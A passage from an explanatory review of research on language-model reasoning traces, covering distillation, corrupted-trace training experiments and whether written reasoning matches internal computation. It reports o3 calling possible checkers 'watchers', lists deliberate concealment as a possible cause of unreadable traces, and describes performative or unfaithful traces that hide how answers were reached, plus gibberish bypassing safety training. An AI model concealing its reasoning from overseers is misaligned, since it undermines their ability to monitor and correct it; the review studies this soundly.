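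Teacher sentences were also more common in traces that led to correct answers. When Liu and colleagues trained new students on the traces with the most teacher sentences, average scores rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with choosing traces at random. This selection favours long traces, so length may explain part of the gain. Boosted sentences were less reliably useful, and in the two smaller models they were more common in wrong answers. Distillation can apparently strengthen a student's existing habits whether or not they help.

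A more direct test is to hold the problems fixed and change the teacher model. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from both a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained four base models on each set. R1's traces often jumped to another idea without following the last one far, while gpt-oss's traces developed longer chains of deduction. The trained models reproduced these patterns, and those trained on R1's traces often got stuck in side branches.

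| Base model | Average score after R1's traces | Average score after gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Two further experiments suggest that much of R1's branching was unnecessary. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted random steps from the training traces, students trained on gpt-oss traces did much worse, but those trained on R1 traces hardly changed. When they removed the R1 traces that branched most often, students trained on the rest improved by an average of 3.6 percentage points across five sets of problems.

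These results count against the idea that hard problems determine the structure of a trace in detail. The two teachers gave correct answers to the same problems but divided their effort differently, and their students learned this difference. The results also count against the idea that the structure is only decoration, since it affected how well the students solved new problems. A functional convention can explain both findings if some conventions are worse than others.

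### Why two companies' models may not be two observations

Models from different companies aren't independent evidence if they learned from each other's outputs, and even shared web text can make them alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 incomplete factual statements and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens the two lists shared by the number of distinct tokens across both, so lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Pairs trained on identical data, without sharing any parameters, averaged 0.48. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22.

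The effect persisted when different organisations had trained the models on the same text, and even when the networks had different designs. It also appeared within the first 1% of training, when the models could recall almost none of the facts, so their similarity can't have come only from both finding the right answers. However, Wu and colleagues measured predictions about facts, not reasoning traces.

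To tell copied habits from necessary steps, researchers need to look at choices that the task leaves open. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use software tools. Any model that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, for example, but only some look up the booking first. The paper compares other models' optional choices with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with reasoning on, matched its choices 82.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 71.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

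This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, since two developers could arrive at the same preferences separately. But when Yang and colleagues distilled a model, they found that its tool habits, by their overall measure, moved towards the teacher's and away from those of an unrelated model. Studies of traces could likewise ignore the steps that every successful solver takes and compare the rest.

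A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared ancestry can matter. If $n$ observations have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve models with a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for the structure of traces, but finding the same moves in twelve models could be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

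### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, sometimes wrote traces that hardly resemble ordinary English. It used some familiar words in unusual ways, for example calling people who might be checking its work "watchers". Other passages seem to have no meaning, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

1a3orn lists six possible causes, several of which could operate at once. The words might be a private shorthand that helps the model think, or useless by-products of rewarding whole attempts. They might also help the model get away from a line of thought that isn't working. The other possibilities are aimless drift, deliberate concealment and a conflict between tendencies the model has learned.

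Deleting the odd words could help narrow down these explanations. If the words are a shorthand, the model's answers should get much worse, and if they are by-products, the answers should hardly change. A small loss would be hard to interpret, though, as a reader of 1a3orn's essay points out. The model might do worse just because it isn't used to traces without these words.

### Are readable traces the default?

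In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether o3 was an exception or a sign of what happens when developers don't intervene. Some thought traces stay readable by default because models learn to write from human text. Others gave more credit to training on readable examples before reinforcement learning begins. A third group thought traces become less readable unless developers train directly for readability, for example by rewarding readable wording.

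Those who see readability as the default point out that other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary prose. They also argue that apparent codes are often imitations of human notes. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears to compress its long traces by dropping verbs and shortening names, but "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes only one. Leaving out letters saves effort for a person, but the computation a model uses depends on the number of tokens. A Chinese phrase in one trace also contains a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a typical mistake for someone typing Chinese by sound.

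Some of the evidence for a good starting point comes from Claude. According to participants in the dispute, Anthropic has said that it stopped directly rewarding the form of traces as of Claude 4.5 but still started training from earlier models' traces. The new traces remained readable, which fits the theory. But those direct rewards had shaped the earlier traces, so the later models may have inherited the effects. Some later OpenAI models share o3's odd words and may also have learned them from earlier traces, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to confirm this.

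Those who emphasise direct pressure have the best controlled evidence, DeepSeek's test of the language reward. Although the model began with readable examples, it mixed languages more and more until DeepSeek rewarded it for consistency. They also cite a Meta report, which found that gibberish usually lowers rewards and declines early in training, but can increase later if some successful attempts happen to contain it.

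However, DeepSeek's test doesn't show that words would lose their usual meanings, because a bilingual reader can follow a trace that switches between English and Chinese. Pressure on the trace also doesn't always make it more readable. OpenAI's later safety training of o3 included examples of traces, and the meaningless repetition seems to have become more common afterwards. Excerpts from before that stage contain less repetition but already use some words in unusual ways, which supports the view that drift had begun.

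More examples are unlikely to settle the argument while developers keep their training methods private. People who believe in drift can attribute any readable trace to undisclosed training pressure, and people who believe readability is the default can attribute any strange trace to faulty training.

The dispute is mainly about wording, which can change while the structure stays the same. In one o3 trace, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, but amid this nonsense it still makes the familiar moves of writing "Let's step back" and restating what it has to produce. Conversely, the students of R1 and gpt-oss differ in structure, although both teachers write recognisable English.

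Outcome rewards give us some reason to expect this separation. A check that catches an error improves the answer whatever word introduces it, so training can preserve the check while the word changes. If the model introduces a check with an unfamiliar word, a reader may not recognize it, and a program that relies on common sentence openings, as ReasonOps does, would miss it.

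## Does the structure help when the content is wrong?

Training on traces with wrong content can still make a model better at solving problems, but how much it helps depends on what is wrong. Researchers have trained models on traces that end in wrong answers, contain random numbers or belong to a different problem. Many of these models improved, which seems to support the view that traces are a learned genre.

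The form of a trace could help in several ways. A model might pick up a style, such as writing at length and often expressing doubt. It might learn a search procedure, such as trying an approach, testing it and going back if it fails. Or it might learn only a format, such as where to put its working and its answer, which later reinforcement learning can build on. Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by damaging the traces in different ways.

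### Wrong numbers and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, correctly solved mathematics problems. This raised its average score on four sets of problems from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with faulty traces. The middle column shows what each fault could look like in the cinema trace.

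| Fault in the training traces | Possible effect on the cinema trace | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | It concludes that people can use 149 seats | 63.1% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | "Wait, that looks too small" becomes "That looks too small" | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | "14 times 10 is 140" becomes "54 times 13 is 827" | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | "14 times 10 is 140" becomes "96 times 52 is 307" | 2.7% |
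| All steps shuffled | It opens with "Wait, that looks too small" | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | Only the solution written after the trace remains | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | A step about the angles of a triangle replaces the multiplication | 44.5% |

The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!", but the collapse to 2.7% shows that this is too strong. The traces with 70% of their digits randomised still contained a lot of information about the right numbers. If a share $c$ of the digits is replaced by random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit remains in any given position with probability

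$$1 - 0.9c$$

At 70% corruption, the right digit still has a probability of 0.37, while each of the nine wrong digits has a probability of 0.07, so a model could still learn that the right digit is the most likely one. At 100% corruption, every digit has a probability of 0.1, so a model trained on the traces would learn to write random numbers. This would explain why the score hardly fell at first and then collapsed.

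Differences of a few points in the table may be chance. For example, removing only 20% of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing all of them. Most of the gap between traces with right and wrong answers comes from three problems in a 30-problem competition.

Training on disordered traces hurt performance much more than training on traces with local errors. The model trained on fully shuffled traces did no better than it had before training, although it wrote long responses full of reasoning keywords. More than 92% of responses from models trained on shuffled traces began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other problems sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

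However, shuffling changes more than form. A step that has moved may depend on a result that the trace hasn't reached yet, and a step from another problem has the wrong content. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore compared local mistakes with incoherence, rather than content with form. Correct content alone wasn't enough. When they trained the model on short, conventional solutions instead of long traces, its average score fell to 43.8%.

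### Traces written to a template

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce the form of a reasoning trace without using a reasoning model. They examined about 17,000 successful traces and found four stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check", "What if" and "Now I see how" marked the shifts between stages. They described these stages and phrases in a prompt and had GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, write traces in that form. They kept 18,242 traces with correct answers and used them to train three smaller models.

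For comparison, they trained the same models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, on templated traces altered to end in a wrong answer, and on answers with no trace. These are the scores on MATH500.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Templated traces, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
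| Templated traces, right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The templated traces were nearly as good as R1's for the two smaller models. They also helped Qwen overtake GPT-4o, which wrote them. On the American competition AIME 2024, Qwen solved 5 of the 30 problems before training and 14 afterward, while GPT-4o solved only 5 even when it followed the template. Qwen therefore can't simply have copied GPT-4o's skill. The traces probably led it to use abilities it already had, as steering did in the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues.

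The models trained on wrong answers improved too, but this is weak evidence that content is unimportant. Lippmann and Yang point out that the reasoning in those traces was correct until the answer, and they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. Changing only the ending still removed about half of the gain for Qwen and nearly 60% for the other two models.

### Traces from the wrong maze

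A model that already knows a lot of mathematics may be able to overlook errors in its training examples. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace of a search algorithm called A* and a correct path. A* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

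$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records every cell that A* adds to its list of candidates or finishes exploring. Since the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check whether a trace follows them.

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between examples, so that each maze had the right path but a trace about a different maze. They later ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary language training, using A* traces written in sentences. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in mazes like those in training and in mazes from a generator that makes longer corridors.

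| Training data | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model did about as well when trained on irrelevant traces as on correct ones, and far better with either than with no traces. On cave-like mazes, it did much better when trained on swapped traces than on correct ones, and Valmeekam and colleagues found this advantage again when they repeated the training from a different random start.

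The results for Qwen3-8B are very different. Training on swapped traces was slightly worse than training on answers alone for both kinds of maze, and only correct traces helped with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those for the small model, because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than before training. But training on answers alone improved it about as much. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have seen maze problems and so mainly needed to learn how to write the answer.

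It isn't clear why swapped traces helped the small model. They gave it thousands of extra passes through the network before it answered, as the dots did in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, and this may have helped. The model may also have learned general facts about mazes from them, such as which cells are neighbours. Training it on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

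Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they replaced some of the traces with irrelevant ones, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of irrelevant traces approached 100%. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore the maze details in them, but one trained on a mix cannot reliably separate the relevant traces from the rest.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't make the traces more likely to be valid. After this training, the small model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of familiar mazes, but none of its traces were valid. A model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2% of them to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

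### Scrambled arithmetic

The results for swapped traces were less favourable on arithmetic problems. The models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* learned from problems that needed up to 15 operations. Those trained on swapped traces solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but a model trained without any traces did better overall, at 87.6% compared with 81.7%. So the models learned to produce irrelevant traces before answering, but this didn't improve their accuracy.

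The study also randomly scrambled the order of the words, names and numbers in the first few sentences of traces and left the remaining sentences intact. The table shows accuracy on the longest problems in the training range and on longer ones.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
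| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 19.9% | 16.5% |

On problems with 15 operations, scrambled traces, which are partly unreadable but contain the right names and numbers, were far more useful than swapped traces, which are well written but unrelated to the problem. This result fits Levy and colleagues' distinction between reasoning tokens, which the model uses to compute, and reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading the same tokens as English. Scrambling can make the text unreadable while preserving much of the tokens' value to the model.

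Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no mistakes in grammar or arithmetic, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed them. They used the wrong quantity in some step, which doesn't affect the answer if the right quantity happens to have the same value.

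The traces also looked more carefully planned than they were. The model almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of planning, but the model's training traces never included unnecessary quantities either. When the researchers trained a model on traces that included every quantity, the share of its traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on problems with 15 operations.

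### Eight wrong sums before reinforcement learning

Developers often train a model on example traces before reinforcement learning, and they usually discard examples with wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether discarding them is necessary. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They identified six common mistakes in the model's own work, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and inserted them into correct solutions.

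The mistakes came in the first or the last equation. They affected the working, the final answer or both, in 10% to 100% of the examples. With one uncorrupted set, this made 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 sets of training data.

Misra and colleagues gave each model two attempts at every test problem and counted the problem as solved if either was right. After imitation training alone, the average score fell from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every example contained a mistake. Correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most harm. But reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised the scores to about 60%, and even the worst of the 361 training sets led to a score only 1.83 percentage points below that of the clean set.

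In a second experiment, each example added two numbers in a three-line trace. One incorrect example had 655 + 115 = 26. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Thousands of full, correct solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30% |

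The most surprising result is that the eight incorrect sums did better than the eight correct ones. Incorrect sums are unlikely to be better preparation, and all the larger sets of correct sums did better than the set of eight, with the best reaching 69.82%. The low score for eight correct sums may therefore be an accident of one training run. If training runs can differ by this much, the 69.30% is uncertain too.

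The examples had their format in common. Without any examples, the model wrote poorly formatted traces, and the test counts an answer only if it follows a particular marker. If a model rarely puts its answer in the right place, reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. The model with no examples also seems to have done worse partly because it was unreliable. When every model got 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1%, and the others were less than 10 points ahead.

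Misra and colleagues say that imitation teaches form and reinforcement learning teaches function. But the form in these examples is much simpler than that of a typical reasoning trace. A single sum contains no plan, doubt or check, so the experiment can't show whether those moves are useful. The study also covers only one small model and one set of easy problems.

### Style, procedure or format?

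No single explanation covers all of these results. The table includes extra computation as a fourth possibility.

| What the trace might provide | Where this explanation works best | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| A style of writing | GPT-4o's templated traces were nearly as useful as R1's | Shuffled traces kept the style, but the model didn't improve |
| A search procedure | Coherent traces with some wrong numbers helped, and incoherent ones didn't | Searches of the wrong maze helped the small model |
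| A format for later training | A few wrong sums prepared a model for reinforcement learning | Li, Cao and colleagues' model improved without reinforcement learning |
| Extra computation | Swapped traces helped the small maze model | Swapped traces didn't help with arithmetic |

The evidence for a search procedure comes from a 32-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics, the model and task most like those in ordinary use. But a search procedure can also be a convention. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted random steps from the traces, performance hardly fell for models trained on R1's traces, unlike for those trained on gpt-oss's, so the value of keeping every step depends on which model wrote the traces.

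If traces are a functional convention, corrupted content should do little harm on familiar problems and more on harder ones. The arithmetic models fit this prediction, and so does Qwen3-8B, since correct traces helped it mainly in unfamiliar mazes. The small maze model doesn't fit, because it did at least as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, even in most of the unfamiliar mazes. This is the best evidence here that the form of a trace can work without any relevant content.

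### Should we stop calling it thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, conclude that people shouldn't read traces as thinking. They suggest that a trace may instead work like an addition to the prompt. If $T$ is the task and $A$ is the added text, the addition is useful whenever

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

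This condition doesn't require $A$ to mean anything to a reader. Even gibberish can strongly affect a model, for example by bypassing its safety training. On this view, models write "hmm" and "aha" because people do, and any match between those words and the model's computation may be a coincidence.

Kambhampati and colleagues also worry that traces create misplaced trust. In an experiment by their group, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. In other work by the group, student models learned best from R1's traces, but human readers found those traces the hardest to interpret. They therefore recommend checking the solution itself and letting the trace take whatever form helps the model.

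The training experiments support part of this argument by showing that a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation, so a model's success doesn't prove that its trace is sound. But a model trained on irrelevant traces will naturally write irrelevant traces, and we can infer little from this about a model whose training traces mostly made sense. Researchers have to test that model after training to find out whether it uses what it writes.

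Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces can sometimes have an interpretable meaning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Kambhampati co-wrote, draws a narrower conclusion than the position paper. It notes that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that meaningful traces matter for solving longer problems. Kambhampati also co-wrote *Beyond Semantics*, so much of the evidence for the position comes from one group of collaborators.

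In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the related claim that traces only look like reasoning, and that this appearance breaks down on problems unlike those in training. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCYR into CCYRN. The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had seen in training, but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations.

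Some models also gave answers that didn't match their steps. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other, all its answers were right even though all its traces were wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could follow the order it was trained on and still get the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem about how much worse a model can do on new data:

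$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error, and $\Delta$ measures how different the training and test data are, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and it limits how badly a model can do but doesn't predict that the model will do badly. If the test contains only combinations that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$. Since no error can exceed $B$, the bound rules nothing out in that case.

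In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Goedecke objects that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning involves choosing between options and changing course when one fails, and a model that applies a fixed sequence of operations never has to do this. This is a good reason not to generalise from the letter task to mathematics, but it applies less to the maze experiments, because A* does compare options and abandon some.

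Goedecke also thinks that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason. This objection is weaker now that Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns in models with up to 14 billion parameters. But those models are still far smaller than the most capable ones, and a strong version of the mirage claim is hard to reconcile with language models producing new mathematical proofs.

Finally, Goedecke complains that Zhao and colleagues compare models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people. People also rely on templates, overthink easy questions and struggle outside their field. If failing on unfamiliar problems made reasoning a mirage, the reasoning of many of Schoenfeld's students would have been a mirage too.

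## Does the written reasoning match what the model computes?

On easy questions, a reasoning model's answer is often settled before it writes any reasoning, yet the trace still reads as deliberation. Researchers call such traces performative. On harder questions, the answer is more likely to form as the model writes.

Researchers cannot directly observe a model settling on an answer, so they infer it by stopping the trace, reading the model's activations or changing what the model has written. These methods can give conflicting results for the same trace.

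### Stopping the trace early

In forced answering, researchers cut a trace off at many different points and make the model answer immediately each time. They note where the answer begins to match the one the model gives after the full trace. If it matches after the first sentence and never changes, the remaining sentences didn't alter the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues used this test before reasoning models existed, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They prompted a 175-billion-parameter model to reason step by step through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it wrote about four sentences per question. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

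A model can also depend on a trace that barely improves its accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting the trace short affected the answers more than it did on any other question set except the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence of a trace, then let the original model continue from there. This test ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order. When they replaced the whole trace with dots, accuracy didn't improve, so extra computation alone didn't seem to explain why traces help. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), however, meaningless filler improved accuracy across tasks and models until it became very long. At least some models can therefore do useful computation that the text doesn't record.

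Forced answering has several weaknesses. On a question with four options, a guess will match the final answer a quarter of the time. The interruption is also unusual for the model, which may itself cause a bad answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that even if the model settled on its answer early, the text it wrote afterwards could still accurately describe how it reached that answer.

### Reading the activations and reading the text

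Researchers can also test for the answer without interrupting the trace. They record the model's activations while it writes, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from them. If the probe succeeds early in the trace, the activations already contained information about the answer. This doesn't show that the model was using that information, or that its answer was already fixed.

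Researchers test how much the text itself reveals by giving only the text of the unfinished trace to a second language model, which predicts the first model's final answer. These predictions depend on how well the second model reads and how readily it guesses.

Suppose a model must choose the planet with the shortest day from (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Venus and (D) Neptune. The table shows an invented trace and what each method might find after each sentence. The percentages are the probabilities for B.

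| Sentence | Probe | Forced answer | Reader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I need to recall how long a day lasts on each of these planets. | 93% | 90% | No answer yet |
| Venus turns very slowly, so it can't be C. | 93% | 91% | No answer yet |
| Mars takes a little over 24 hours. | 94% | 93% | No answer yet |
| Neptune takes about 16 hours and Jupiter about 10. | 96% | 97% | B |
| So Jupiter has the shortest day, and the answer is B. | 97% | 99% | B |

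The probe and the forced answer point to Jupiter before the model has compared any planets, but the text doesn't give that answer until the fourth sentence. On a question that required a long calculation, all three columns might show low confidence at first and rise together. We can't tell from either pattern what the middle sentences contributed. The model may have used them to check that Neptune's day wasn't shorter, or they may have had no effect.

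### How early do models settle on an answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most MMLU questions call for recall, while GPQA questions usually need several steps of reasoning. The reader model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

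An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, did hardly better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which combine the activations from all the tokens so far and learn which to weight most. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe predicted the model's final answer 88% of the time, and the best single-token probe 32%. This suggests that the model doesn't encode its current answer at every token.

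A powerful probe might solve the question itself instead of detecting the model's answer. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random answers, and it scored 28%, about chance. This is a weak control, because even a powerful probe couldn't do well on new questions after training on random answers. The agreement with forced answering is better evidence that the probe detects the model's answer, since forced answering doesn't require training a separate classifier.

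Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap in accuracy between these methods and the reader model. To put a number on it, they divided the traces into 20 equal parts and compared how fast each method's accuracy rose:

$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

$\Delta$ is the average slope of a method's accuracy over the trace. A second rate uses forced answering instead of the probe.

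| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These rates measure how much the accuracy gap between the probe and the reader narrows over a trace, not the share of traces that were performative. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the reader's rises from 45% to 95%. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the rate is 0.40, close to R1's on MMLU. The rate would miss a gap that never closed, since a reader that stayed 50 points behind throughout would produce a rate of 0.

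On GPQA, R1's text and activations became more informative at almost the same pace. The result for gpt-oss is less clear. Its probe, trained on MMLU, predicted only 51% of its GPQA answers, compared with 68% for R1's probe. But forced answering also gave a fairly high rate, so a poor probe can't be the whole explanation.

A closer estimate of the share of performative traces counts those in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step onward. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces (41%) and 124 of gpt-oss's 514 (24%). In one such trace, R1 answered a question about the meaning of "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

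How closely the written reasoning matches the computation also depends on model size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models distilled from R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and reader was also smaller in the distilled models, at least in the first half. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

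Some of the gap may come from the reader model's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to give no answer rather than guess too early, while the probe and forced answering always had to choose a letter. But with the same instructions, the reader model roughly matched the probe on R1's GPQA traces, so the instructions can't explain the contrast between the two sets of questions.

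We would expect this contrast from a functional convention, in which the text matches internal states where the model needs the writing and matches them less elsewhere. R1 went through the options three times on a question it could answer at once, so it doesn't write only what the problem demands. But if its traces were only a learned genre, the text and activations should also have diverged on GPQA.

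Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which include being truthful, staying relevant and saying no more than necessary. Rewarding correct answers somewhat encourages a model to keep its trace relevant and accurate, since later steps build on earlier ones, but doesn't encourage it to be brief or to state an answer as soon as it has one.

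### Does a longer trace mean more work?

If models wrote only as much as they needed, the length of a trace would show how hard the model had worked. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* with the kind of maze problem that Valmeekam and colleagues used. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and their A* search traces. The number of operations A* takes to solve a maze is an exact measure of its difficulty.

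The model solved 80% of new mazes from the generator that had produced its training examples, and its traces tended to be longer for harder ones. On mazes in another style, trace length was no longer related to difficulty. Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids without walls. It found a valid path in only 5, and in some cases it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. They conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training examples, and that the apparent effort on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall.

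An empty grid is easy for a person but unfamiliar to a model that has only seen mazes, so the long traces may reflect confusion rather than performance. This model learned only by imitating A*, and nothing in its training rewarded it for adjusting its effort. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that larger reasoning models write more on harder questions, but that among several attempts at the same question, shorter traces did better.

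Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, looked for signs of difficulty other than length. A model's activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the point moves as the model writes. If $h_t$ is the point at step $t$ of $T$, the directness of the path is

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

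or the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A longer path is almost bound to be less direct, so Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for the length of the trace. In competitive programming, the six reasoning models then took more direct paths on harder problems, with a median correlation of 0.41 between directness and difficulty. For the corresponding ordinary models it was −0.04. The difference was much smaller in mathematics, and in logic puzzles both groups showed the effect about equally.

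So in at least one field, a problem's difficulty affects something about how reasoning models compute, as well as how much they write. We can't tell from the shape of the path what changes in the computation, or whether the written reasoning describes that change.

### Replacing, removing and hiding steps

Probes and forced answers show when an answer becomes available but not which sentences produced it. For that, researchers have to change the trace. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did so by resampling. They kept a trace up to a certain sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations from that point, then compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Since the model might simply write the same sentence again, they counted only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning:

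$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the answers with and without the original. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of answers are. If the model is right 80% of the time with a sentence but 30% without it, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the sentence's importance is 0.84 bits. If the sentence makes no difference, its importance is 0.

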